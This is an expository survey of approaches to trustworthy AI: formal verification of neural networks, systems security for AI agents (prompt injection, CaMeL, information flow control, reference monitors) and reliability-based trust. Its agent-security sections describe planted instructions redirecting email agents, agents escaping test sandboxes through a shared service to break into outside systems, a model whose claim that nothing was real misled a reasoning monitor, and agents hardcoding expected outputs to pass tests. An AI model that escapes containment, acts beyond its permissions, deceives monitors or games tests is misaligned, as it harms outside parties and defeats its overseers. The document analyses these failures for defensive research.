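An annual competition shows how far exact verification has come. Each tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or produce an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

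The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. A high success rate on such a collection is weak evidence about any one model. Contributors, some of whom also compete, propose the problems and set the time limits, and the competing teams vote on which sets of problems enter the main track. One contributor produced a better measure by training six image classifiers for certifiable robustness and running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The radius r is the largest permitted change to each brightness value.

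| Data and radius r | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

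The accuracies are low even though the changes are small. At a radius of two brightness levels, the regular CIFAR-10 network is either wrong or open to attack on at least 27% of the images. At eight levels, which few people would notice in a photograph, its counterpart is proved robust on barely a third. Because of the verifier's limits, the first two rows give only a range for each network's robust accuracy. The wide network's lies between 60.3% and 74.6%, and the regular one's between 66.0% and 72.6%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two, but nobody has proved it.

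Like other programs, verifiers have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools, including one for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Most problems have no known answer, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The developers of α,β-CROWN contributed a set of problems with hidden counterexamples to catch false proofs. Many verifiers also assume exact real arithmetic, but the deployed network runs on a computer that rounds, so its output near a decision boundary can differ from what was proved. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

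The largest network in the competition still had less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion. Another of the benchmarks shows that language poses difficulties besides scale. It uses questions to chatbots, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with only 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier has to prove that this small network gives the right class for every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

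### Proofs about systems and about single answers

Some researchers would rather prove something about the system that contains the model. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), discuss a car that brakes automatically when a neural network detects an obstacle. Nobody can formally specify which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian, but an engineer can easily specify that the car must keep a minimum distance from whatever is in front of it. The engineer then works back from that requirement to the errors the network can make without causing a collision. For example, missing a lorry for a tenth of a second might be harmless if the lorry is far away but dangerous if it is near.

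A proof of this kind also needs a mathematical description of roads, weather and other drivers. Seshia and colleagues list modelling the environment as a main challenge, along with writing the specification, describing the learned component, making verification fast enough and designing systems that are correct from the start.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Seshia co-wrote, proposes a similar structure for advanced AI in general. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that operates the gates of a dam, the world model would cover rainfall and water flow, and the specification might limit the chance of a flood downstream to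 one in a million per year. The verifier would then have to prove that the way the AI operates the gates keeps the chance of a flood within that limit.

This approach addresses effects that people care about, which a limit on pixel changes does not, but its guarantee depends on the world model. If the model of the dam leaves out landslides, the town can still flood even though the proof is valid. The approach looks realistic for a dam because the physics is well understood. For an AI that gives medical or political advice, the world model would have to describe how people react, and nobody has one accurate enough to support a bound of one in a million.

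A more modest idea is to prove individual answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train a model to give an answer and then prove to a simple checking program that the answer is right. One of their tasks is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60, a model could answer 12 and add the numbers 3 and −4 as its proof. The checker confirms that 12 divides both 84 and 60, and that 3 × 84 − 4 × 60 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide 3 × 84 − 4 × 60, which is 12, so no common divisor can be larger than 12.

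The checker's protection holds for every input. A badly trained or hostile model can fail to produce a proof, but it cannot get a wrong answer accepted, except with a small probability in versions where the checker uses randomness. Training affects only how often the model succeeds. A small model trained on examples of accepted proofs proved its answers about 60% of the time, and one also trained on the intermediate steps reached about 96%. When a proof fails, the user gets no answer, which is a fail-safe default. The method works only for questions whose answers a program can check. The insurer has no such program, because nothing in an applicant's file proves that the applicant will stay healthy.

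### Proving the wrong property

The main objection to the formal view is that the property proved may not be the one people want. The best-studied case is robustness within a fixed radius r, which Papernot offered only as a toy policy. Suppose, as an extreme example, that r is 0.5 per pixel and that a classifier reads handwritten digits in which every pixel is either black (0) or white (1). A uniformly grey image lies within r of every digit. A classifier whose answer never changes within r must therefore give every digit the same label as the grey image, so it satisfies the policy perfectly but cannot tell digits apart.

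Smaller radii produce milder forms of the same failure, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues studied in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019). A normal adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true label stays the same. The researchers looked for the reverse, changes within the radius that make a person see a different digit while the model's answer stays the same. Models trained to be robust within the radius were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended models, because they had learned to ignore differences that matter.

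Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) then did the same to models with certificates, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They made small changes to images of digits, for which a proof guaranteed that the model would keep its answer, but human labellers said that the images now showed different digits. The proofs were correct, so the model was guaranteed to give a wrong answer for these images.

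Defenders of the formal view can reply that the fault is in the choice of r. A change of two brightness levels out of 255 does not turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so a classifier should ignore it. A proof for that radius establishes something necessary, though far from sufficient. They can add that the mistake was discovered because the policy was exact. Tramèr and colleagues could show inputs that met the policy and were still misclassified, which would be impossible if the policy only required a model to be "robust".

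In some fields, the specification comes from outside machine learning. One of the competition's benchmarks consists of 45 small networks that use five measurements of an aircraft's situation to advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for them in 2017. One requires, roughly, that a network never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Pilots would recognise this rule, and it covers a whole region of situations instead of small changes around recorded examples. Some of the original proofs took days, whereas the competition now allows each tool about two minutes per property.

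These replies are convincing where engineers can describe the inputs with a few physical measurements, but they help much less with photographs and text. A small r leaves out most attacks on images, such as rotating the image or putting stickers on a stop sign, and a large r rules out some correct answers. Even differential privacy, the most successful definition in the field, does not cover everything people mean by privacy. Abadi and colleagues note that many people worry about what a finished model can infer about them from data they later submit, and that private training does not address this. For example, a model trained without any records from a smoker's family can still estimate that smoker's risk of cancer.

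### Machine-checked code and learned weights

Proofs about ordinary software have recently become easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes them, running each on vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and wrote the proofs. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

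Proofs can expose bugs that tests miss. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists some of the bugs the project uncovered. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that random testing is unlikely to hit. Claude also fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those bounds, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, but the library could still compute the wrong result.

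The choice of specification therefore matters more when proofs are easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck because AI does much of the proving. For example, a theorem quoted in kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* establishes that compressing any file under one gigabyte with a certain program and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, though it would save no space. Ordinary users would notice that failure at once, but gaps that only an attacker would look for are harder to notice. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, warns that verified applications may still behave in unexpected ways that let hackers in.

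None of this proves what a learned model will do. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a proof that it won't crash holds for any parameters, whether they come from the insurer's trained model, an untrained model full of random numbers, or a model with a backdoor, which may be undetectable to any efficient test. A prover can also check ordinary code one function or loop at a time because programmers write it in parts with separate purposes, but training doesn't divide a network's parameters into such parts. Above all, "assesses each applicant correctly" has no formal definition that a proof could use, unlike "does not crash", which means the same thing for every program.

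The project did not need any guarantee about Claude itself. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs against the specifications. As long as Rocq worked correctly, a mistake by Claude could waste computing time but could not get a faulty proof accepted. People still had to check that the specifications were right, since Claude had written those too.

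## The systems view: keep the model untrusted

The independent check on Claude's proofs has a counterpart in AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or an email account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the security policy in the system around it. Better training may make harmful actions rarer, but the policy should hold even if the training fails.

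### What has to work

A system's *trusted computing base* is the set of parts that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. On an ordinary computer, it includes the processor and the core of the operating system. Designers try to keep it small enough to inspect and out of attackers' reach.

Suppose a company instructs its email agent never to send confidential files to outsiders. The model is then part of the trusted computing base, because the rule holds only if the model follows it. If a short program between the model and the mail server blocks such messages instead, the company has to trust that program rather than the model.

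A second language model that watches the first would not achieve the same thing. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, an earlier paper by the same group, points out that if a monitor correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the other 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker can also learn from the failures. Cryptography can also fail by chance, but the difficulty of certain mathematical problems limits how often it does, and nobody has a comparable limit for a language model.

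### An agent that reads email and sends files

Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Send Bob the document he asked for at our last meeting." A colleague has emailed the minutes, which give the document's title and Bob's address. The assistant can read the user's mailbox, open files on the company's drive and send messages. An attacker who gets text into the minutes could add an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, or replace Bob's address with another.

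The model may not detect this, because it receives the user's request and the minutes as one stream of text. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that no known method reliably makes a language model follow instructions in one part of that stream and ignore them in another. The assistant also has access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and a way to send information out. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), an agent with all three can cause harm while following its task.

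Under the principle of least privilege, the assistant should be able only to read the minutes, open one document and send one message. A reference monitor enforces these limits at the *action boundary*, the point where the model's output becomes a real operation. If the model writes a command to forward the mailbox, the monitor blocks it because forwarding the mailbox is not a permitted action. It does so whether an attacker misled the model or the model made a mistake. However, the monitor has to cover every route, because if the assistant can also run commands on the user's computer, it might send the mailbox that way.

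These limits do not stop the attacker who changed Bob's address, because the assistant still sends one document in one message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that access control in general has this weakness, because planted instructions can still get data out in a plausible email if the system lets an agent send mail.

*Information flow control* deals with this by tracking where data goes. The system labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it, and anything computed from the data inherits the labels. The system marks the address in the minutes as unverified. If the policy allows sending documents only to addresses from the user or the company's address book, the monitor blocks the message or asks the user to approve it. It does the same with Bob's real address if he is not in the address book.

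### Eleven attacks

Christodorescu and colleagues tested their position on eleven published attacks against agents, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code. For each attack, they identified which principles the product had breached.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that breached it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows, and outsiders' text does not direct the agent | 11 |
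| Least privilege | The agent has only the access that its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Every route to a protected action goes through a check | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Neither an attacker nor the agent can alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Human weak link | The design allows for people's mistakes and for attempts to trick them | 2 |

The paper mentions a few more breaches in its descriptions of individual attacks. In one, a coding agent could edit the settings file that listed the commands it was allowed to run without approval. Conventional software has had similar flaws, and the usual remedy is to make such files read-only for the program they restrict.

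The eleven attacks are not a random sample. Johann Rehberger, who co-wrote the paper, had published ten of them, and most began with planted text, so it is unsurprising that all eleven involved information flow. The paper's remedies are less certain than its diagnoses. For an attack on a browsing agent, it recommends sandboxing or information flow control but adds that building such a mechanism for learned models is an open problem. The analysis gives good reason to think the old principles identify what went wrong, but it can't show that a useful agent could satisfy them all.

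### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a working design that satisfies many of them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models, one that plans and one that reads. For the request about Bob's document, it works roughly as follows:

1. The planning model sees the user's request but not the minutes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language: fetch the minutes, extract the title and the address, open the document, send it.
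2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program has to make sense of outsiders' text, the interpreter calls the reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and carries the tags over to whatever the program computes from it.
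5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies it.

An instruction hidden in the minutes cannot add a step, because the planning model never reads it. But the instruction can still make the reading model return the wrong address. The tags and policies are meant to protect against this, since Willison's original proposal did not.

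The main test of such designs is AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, give CaMeL's published result as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found larger drops in task completion. When *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL through an adapter, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

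Much of the performance loss comes from planning without seeing the data. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) switched the policies off and still measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points across five models on another benchmark, AssetOpsBench. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the loss may shrink further as models get better at planning.

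The measured benefit is also shrinking. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, CaMeL cut the average rate of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed, and cite a large study in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. For the best models, the case for CaMeL therefore depends mostly on attacks outside the benchmark.

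The remaining 0.2% of attacks succeeded because one agent passed text from a website to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. The system as a whole broke CaMeL's rules even though each agent followed them. Peters-Gill and colleagues then had the agents send instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.

CaMeL's own interpreter has flaws as well. Garby and colleagues note that nobody has proved its tracking sound, and they describe a leak. CaMeL updates a variable's tags only when the program changes the variable, but an unchanged variable can also reveal a secret. For example, if a program changes a flag from "yes" to "no" whenever a balance is low, a flag that is still "yes" reveals that the balance is high. Their alternative has machine-checked proofs of its information flow guarantees.

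### From a request to a policy

CaMeL's designers admit, in a passage Willison quotes, that users must write and maintain its policy functions, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down until they agree to everything.

The earlier paper by Christodorescu and colleagues shows why this is hard. A user tells a browsing agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers track their work. A suitable policy lets the agent open that page and write in its comment box, and forbids everything else on the site. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue. The agent no longer needs to write anything, but it may need to read a second issue that the first one depends on. The system could start over with a new policy, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Otherwise it has to revise the policy when the model's input already contains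 text from strangers.

The user may want the agent to follow a link to the second issue, but that means acting on something the agent read on a web page. A rule against obeying any outside text would block planted instructions, but it would also block much of what makes agents useful. The same problem arises if the user asks the email assistant to copy in everyone who attended the meeting, because the assistant has to get the names from the minutes.

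Christodorescu and colleagues want software to translate such requests into formal policies. Ideally, the policy would match the request on every action in every situation the system could reach. Nobody can fully check this, because ordinary language is ambiguous and the meaning of words such as "sensitive" depends on context. Existing translators usually rely on a language model whose output nobody validates, which puts a model back in the trusted computing base.

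Even an imperfect written policy has advantages over a model's learned behaviour. People can read it, and programs can analyse it. Removing one permission also never restores another that was removed earlier, whereas retraining a model to stop one behaviour may bring back another that earlier training had stopped.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower limitation of CaMeL, which checks one tool call at a time and so has no natural way to enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket before finishing". The paper's system checks the planning model's whole program before it runs and, if the program breaks a rule, sends it back for repair.

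### When everything gets every label

Information flow control is also harder to apply to language models. In an ordinary program, software can track which variables went into a result. A language model mixes everything in its input, and nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced a given sentence of the output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did.

If the assistant summarises 40 emails, the summary inherits all 40 sources, so only people allowed to read every email may read it. That might be the user alone. The monitor will then stop the assistant from sending Bob any sentence from the summary, even one taken from an email he wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues call this label explosion. They suggest estimating how much each input affected the output, for instance by removing it and seeing what changes, but present this as research still to do. For now, somebody has to authorise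 exceptions, and could make a mistake each time.

CaMeL limits the problem by giving the reading model small, separate jobs. This works less well for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard, Papernot and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a full plan with branches for whatever might appear on screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

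### Permitted actions that do harm

Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that leaves the plan intact. If the plan includes a step to close any cookie notice that appears, an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one, and the agent clicks on it as planned. A policy can't easily forbid this, because the action is only a click at a position on the screen.

Singh and Srinivasa demonstrated a related failure with a coding agent that uploads status reports to an approved service. When they cut off the agent's network access, none of the harm they were looking for occurred, but the agent completed only half of the 24 ordinary runs in the larger of their two main experiments. They then let a trusted program deliver requests to the approved service. The reports arrived again, but so did a secret that planted text had told the agent to include, because the program checked where a message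 was going but not what it contained. A filter for known secrets allowed all the ordinary work and stopped most of the leaks, though two attacks got past it. The experiments used one small model, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but even one such leak shows that a message to an approved destination can be unsafe.

Permissions help even less against ordinary mistakes. If CaMeL's reading model picks last year's version of the document, the assistant can send it to Bob with every tag in order, and he will work from the wrong figures. The insurer could restrict its classifier to one applicant's file and three possible answers, but all three are permitted, so the monitor would not stop a wrong one. Advocates of the systems view can fairly reply that they aim to limit damage, not to correct the model's judgement. For an agent that moves files, that may be most of what the owner needs, but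 a medical model can do its worst harm through its answers.

### The containment failures of 2026

Another objection is that a capable model may escape. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of an isolated test environment. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the agents used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions and to communicate between runs that were meant to be separate. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, all without an outside attacker directing them.

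Christodorescu and colleagues reply that the environment had breached the principles because the shared service gave the agents an unchecked route out and more access than they needed. This explains the failure well, but one could say something similar after almost any escape. The reply would be more convincing if engineers could show in advance that a large system has no such route. They acknowledge that this is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large general-purpose services.

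In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered outsiders' systems. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises that one outside partner had built. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

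The models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. An internal research model stopped after realising its surroundings were real, although reruns suggested that this was partly luck. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary, and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but the September assessment also blamed the models for biased reasoning and recklessness.

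The assessment supports the systems view. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended. Anthropic also tested a newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. Such failures are to be expected when one learned model guards another, although Anthropic's separate live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

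But the trusted computing base for these exercises also included a partner's network settings, which were wrong. Once the isolation failed, the outcome depended on how the models behaved. Anthropic therefore calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense". In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Training made a large difference, but a 30% rate is still far too high to run the models without containment.

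Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Isolation would not have helped, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. Only a finer-grained policy or better behaviour could have prevented the harm.

### Models as insider risks

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like insiders who could endanger the organisation. Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models* quotes his reasoning that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, even without malice. He said companies should therefore contain a model from the start and ensure that an authorised person can always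 stop it mid-task. He concluded that the most trustworthy system would be the one that lets people "trust the model the least".

Most of this matches the position of Christodorescu and colleagues, including the requirement that a model be unable to extend its own permissions. The comparison with employees also suggests that containment alone is not enough. Companies restrict what their staff can access, but they also choose staff carefully and review their work, because someone who never exceeds their permissions can still do the job badly. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), Nadella proposes having a separate model or an independent mechanism verify recommendations with serious consequences. Different models often make the same mistakes, which would make a second model less useful as a check.

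## The reliability view: trust dependable performance

The reliability view holds that a machine learning system is trustworthy if it performs dependably in the conditions where people use it. People can check how a system's decisions turn out without understanding how it reaches them, as a manager can with an employee. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022) gives a similar engineering definition, in which a computer system is trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on its service. Policymakers often take a related approach and define trustworthiness as a set of qualities, such as safety, fairness and privacy.

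### Results that nobody can check step by step

Computer simulations raise a similar problem. A simulated epidemic takes more steps than anyone could check, so scientists could never believe its results if they had to check every step first. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

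They adapted this from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. One good cup from an unreliable machine is luck and tells you little about the next. If the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, and you don't have to know how the machine works. For Goldman it was enough that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also want scientists to give reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of evidence:

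- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several different models and see whether they agree. (In this usage, robustness has nothing to do with attackers.)
- The history of successes and failures with the same techniques.
- Expert knowledge, both in building the simulation and in judging whether its results are plausible.

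Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger sources of reliability than expert knowledge, which can be idiosyncratic, but they cannot say how much each contributes. The order can also change, as in climate science, where expert knowledge matters more because validation data are scarce.

Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness analysis. One represented individual people, and the other represented regional populations linked by travel. Their predictions of when the epidemic would peak agreed closely, although the second simulation's estimate of the share of people affected was 5% to 10% higher. Since the simulations had such different structures, their agreement is a good reason to believe the predicted timing.

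Durán and Formanek think that much of their argument extends to other uses of computers, but some of the evidence for reliability is weaker for learned models. Different classifiers often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Verification is also harder because learned models, unlike simulations, don't implement equations that scientists wrote down beforehand. Nobody has an equation for who will get cancer, for example. Trust in a learned model therefore depends mostly on validation and the model's track record.

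### Why a good average is not enough

Developers usually summarise a track record as an average. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, argue that an average is not always enough when mistakes can hurt people. They define safety as minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harms. A *harm* is an unwanted outcome whose severity exceeds some threshold, such as a missed tumour but not a poor film recommendation. *Risk* is the expected severity when the probabilities are known. *Epistemic uncertainty* is not knowing the probabilities themselves, though somebody could in principle learn them.

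Standard training minimises the average loss, which Varshney and Alemzadeh find inadequate for several reasons:

- The loss measures how far a prediction is from the right answer and ignores the human cost. Two models can both have a 6% error even though one sends healthy people for unnecessary tests and the other overlooks cancers.
- The training examples may come from a different source than the cases the model will meet, and the developer may be unable to find out how the two differ.
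- Even a proper sample can contain few or no examples of rare cases. The model's answer there depends mostly on the kind of function the developer chose, as with the insurer's nearsighted applicant.
- An average describes a very large number of cases, but a particular clinic may see only a few. If a model has a true error of 1% and a clinic uses it on 20 patients, there is about an 18% chance of at least one mistake, and the error rate at that clinic is then 5% or more.

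In a later article, *Trustworthy Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Varshney (2019) writes that the superhuman results in the news hold "only in the average case". Varshney's examples include fatal crashes of self-driving cars under unusual combinations of conditions that were missing from their training. Some models for reading chest X-rays gave weight to text in the image instead of the patient's anatomy. Such a model could have an excellent record at one hospital and fail at another that labels its images differently.

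Varshney and Alemzadeh borrow four remedies from engineering. The first is to remove the hazard, as airship builders do by not using hydrogen. For a model, this could mean using only features that cause the outcome, which would rule out the text on an X-ray. The second is a safety margin, such as a rule that the risk of harm to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. The third is to fail safely, as a fuse does. A model can do this by passing doubtful cases to a person. The fourth is procedures around the model, such as audits and user training.

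### Reliable at what?

A performance record means little until someone specifies what the system is supposed to do reliably. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call this specification the *contract*. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil it. A person trusts the model if they believe it can do so and accept that they will be worse off if they are wrong, so trust requires having something at stake.

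The contract doesn't have to be high accuracy. Suppose a credit-scoring model is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are equally large. Its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer can still rely on it for salaried applicants, but needs to know its accuracy for that group, not just the average.

Jacovi and colleagues also separate warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher can test this by measuring how much users trust a model, secretly making the model worse, and measuring again. If their trust does not fall, it must come from something else, such as an attractive interface.

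Users can gain warranted trust by understanding how a model reasons or by seeing how it behaves. The second way amounts to trusting the evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues say this requires that the test data represent the cases that matter, that those cases not change much over time, and that a good score show that the model can keep the contract. *Trust in AI* (2022) turns this kind of evidence into a score, the evaluator's subjective probability that the model will keep a given contract.

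Practitioners seem to agree broadly on the contract. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners, held in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and aviation. They converged on defining a trustworthy system as one that carries out its intended task, behaves consistently, and has no unintended behaviour. This is close to Papernot's policy that a system should solve its task and only its task. One interviewee, who works on defence surveillance, wanted small changes in the input to produce small changes in the output, and wanted the system to have no contact with "some secret server somewhere".

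The interviewees disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this definition. Some measure results in use, while others rely on staged testing and risk analysis. Others accept some variation in the output and monitor it for drift, and some treat the model as untrusted and contain it. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, so the study cannot show how common each approach is. They also used language models to help summarise the interviews, but checked the summaries and treated the transcripts as authoritative.

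Generative models fit the shared definition badly because their output varies. An interviewee who develops crew-planning software for airlines described the problem of answers that are right eight times out of ten when nobody can tell which two are wrong. A software architect for driver-assistance systems aims for at most one failure per 100 million hours, and said that the tools to show this do not yet exist. Road testing alone could hardly show such a low failure rate. If failures occur at random and at a constant rate, 95% confidence requires about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take 10,000 cars driving day and night for more than three years, and the developers would probably update the software before then.

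### When the conditions change

After an update, a system's old record may no longer apply. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) considers a criterion under which an AI system remains the same system only if it keeps its function, its required qualities and its level of trustworthiness. Under this criterion, retraining a hospital's triage system overnight could produce a new system, unless the specification had allowed for the change. In *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, Ceragioli and Primiero (2025) discuss a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on a local branch's data. They grade such copies by how many of the original's outputs the copies preserve, and how closely. They cite earlier work on inexact copies of computational models, which found that such copies inherit the original's violations of safety properties but do not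 reliably inherit its compliance.

One of the practitioners described how engineers gave an underwater robotic vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle, and its emergency stop had to end the run.

An attacker can make a model's track record irrelevant without changing the model. Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a similar situation, other things being equal, and an attacker deliberately creates a different situation. Suppose one honest query in a million causes a serious error. The error barely affects the record, but an attacker who discovers it can cause it with every query. A backdoor likewise does not affect the record until somebody uses its trigger.

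Even a record of passed tests can mislead. One interviewee warned that AI agents sometimes cheat by writing the expected outputs directly into a program instead of solving the problem.

Defenders of the reliability view can reply that attackers are part of the conditions of use, so a proper evaluation should include them. Jacovi and colleagues point out that developers can build test sets for a particular contract, including resistance to attack. Robust accuracy is then another measure of reliability. Such tests improve the evidence, but real attackers can study the finished system and choose an attack that no tester tried. Under computational reliabilism, mathematical verification is also evidence, so a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind would count. Trust in the system's resistance to those attacks would then rest mostly on the proof and very little on the track record.

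A second reply is that many systems face little risk of attack and get quick feedback. The developer of the crew-planning software pointed out that airlines have for decades used optimisation programs they could not inspect, and judged them by their results. In that developer's experience, AI is most useful for repairing schedules during disruptions, when a bad answer shows within seconds, and least useful for monthly planning. A track record is good evidence when attacks are unlikely and errors show quickly, but much weaker evidence when failures go unnoticed or a single one would be a disaster.

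### Lists of qualities

Reliability also leaves out much of what people want from a system. A model could reject loan applicants dependably and still be unfair or careless with their data. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. They overlap considerably:

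| EU expert group (2019) | Nearest NIST characteristics (2023) |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
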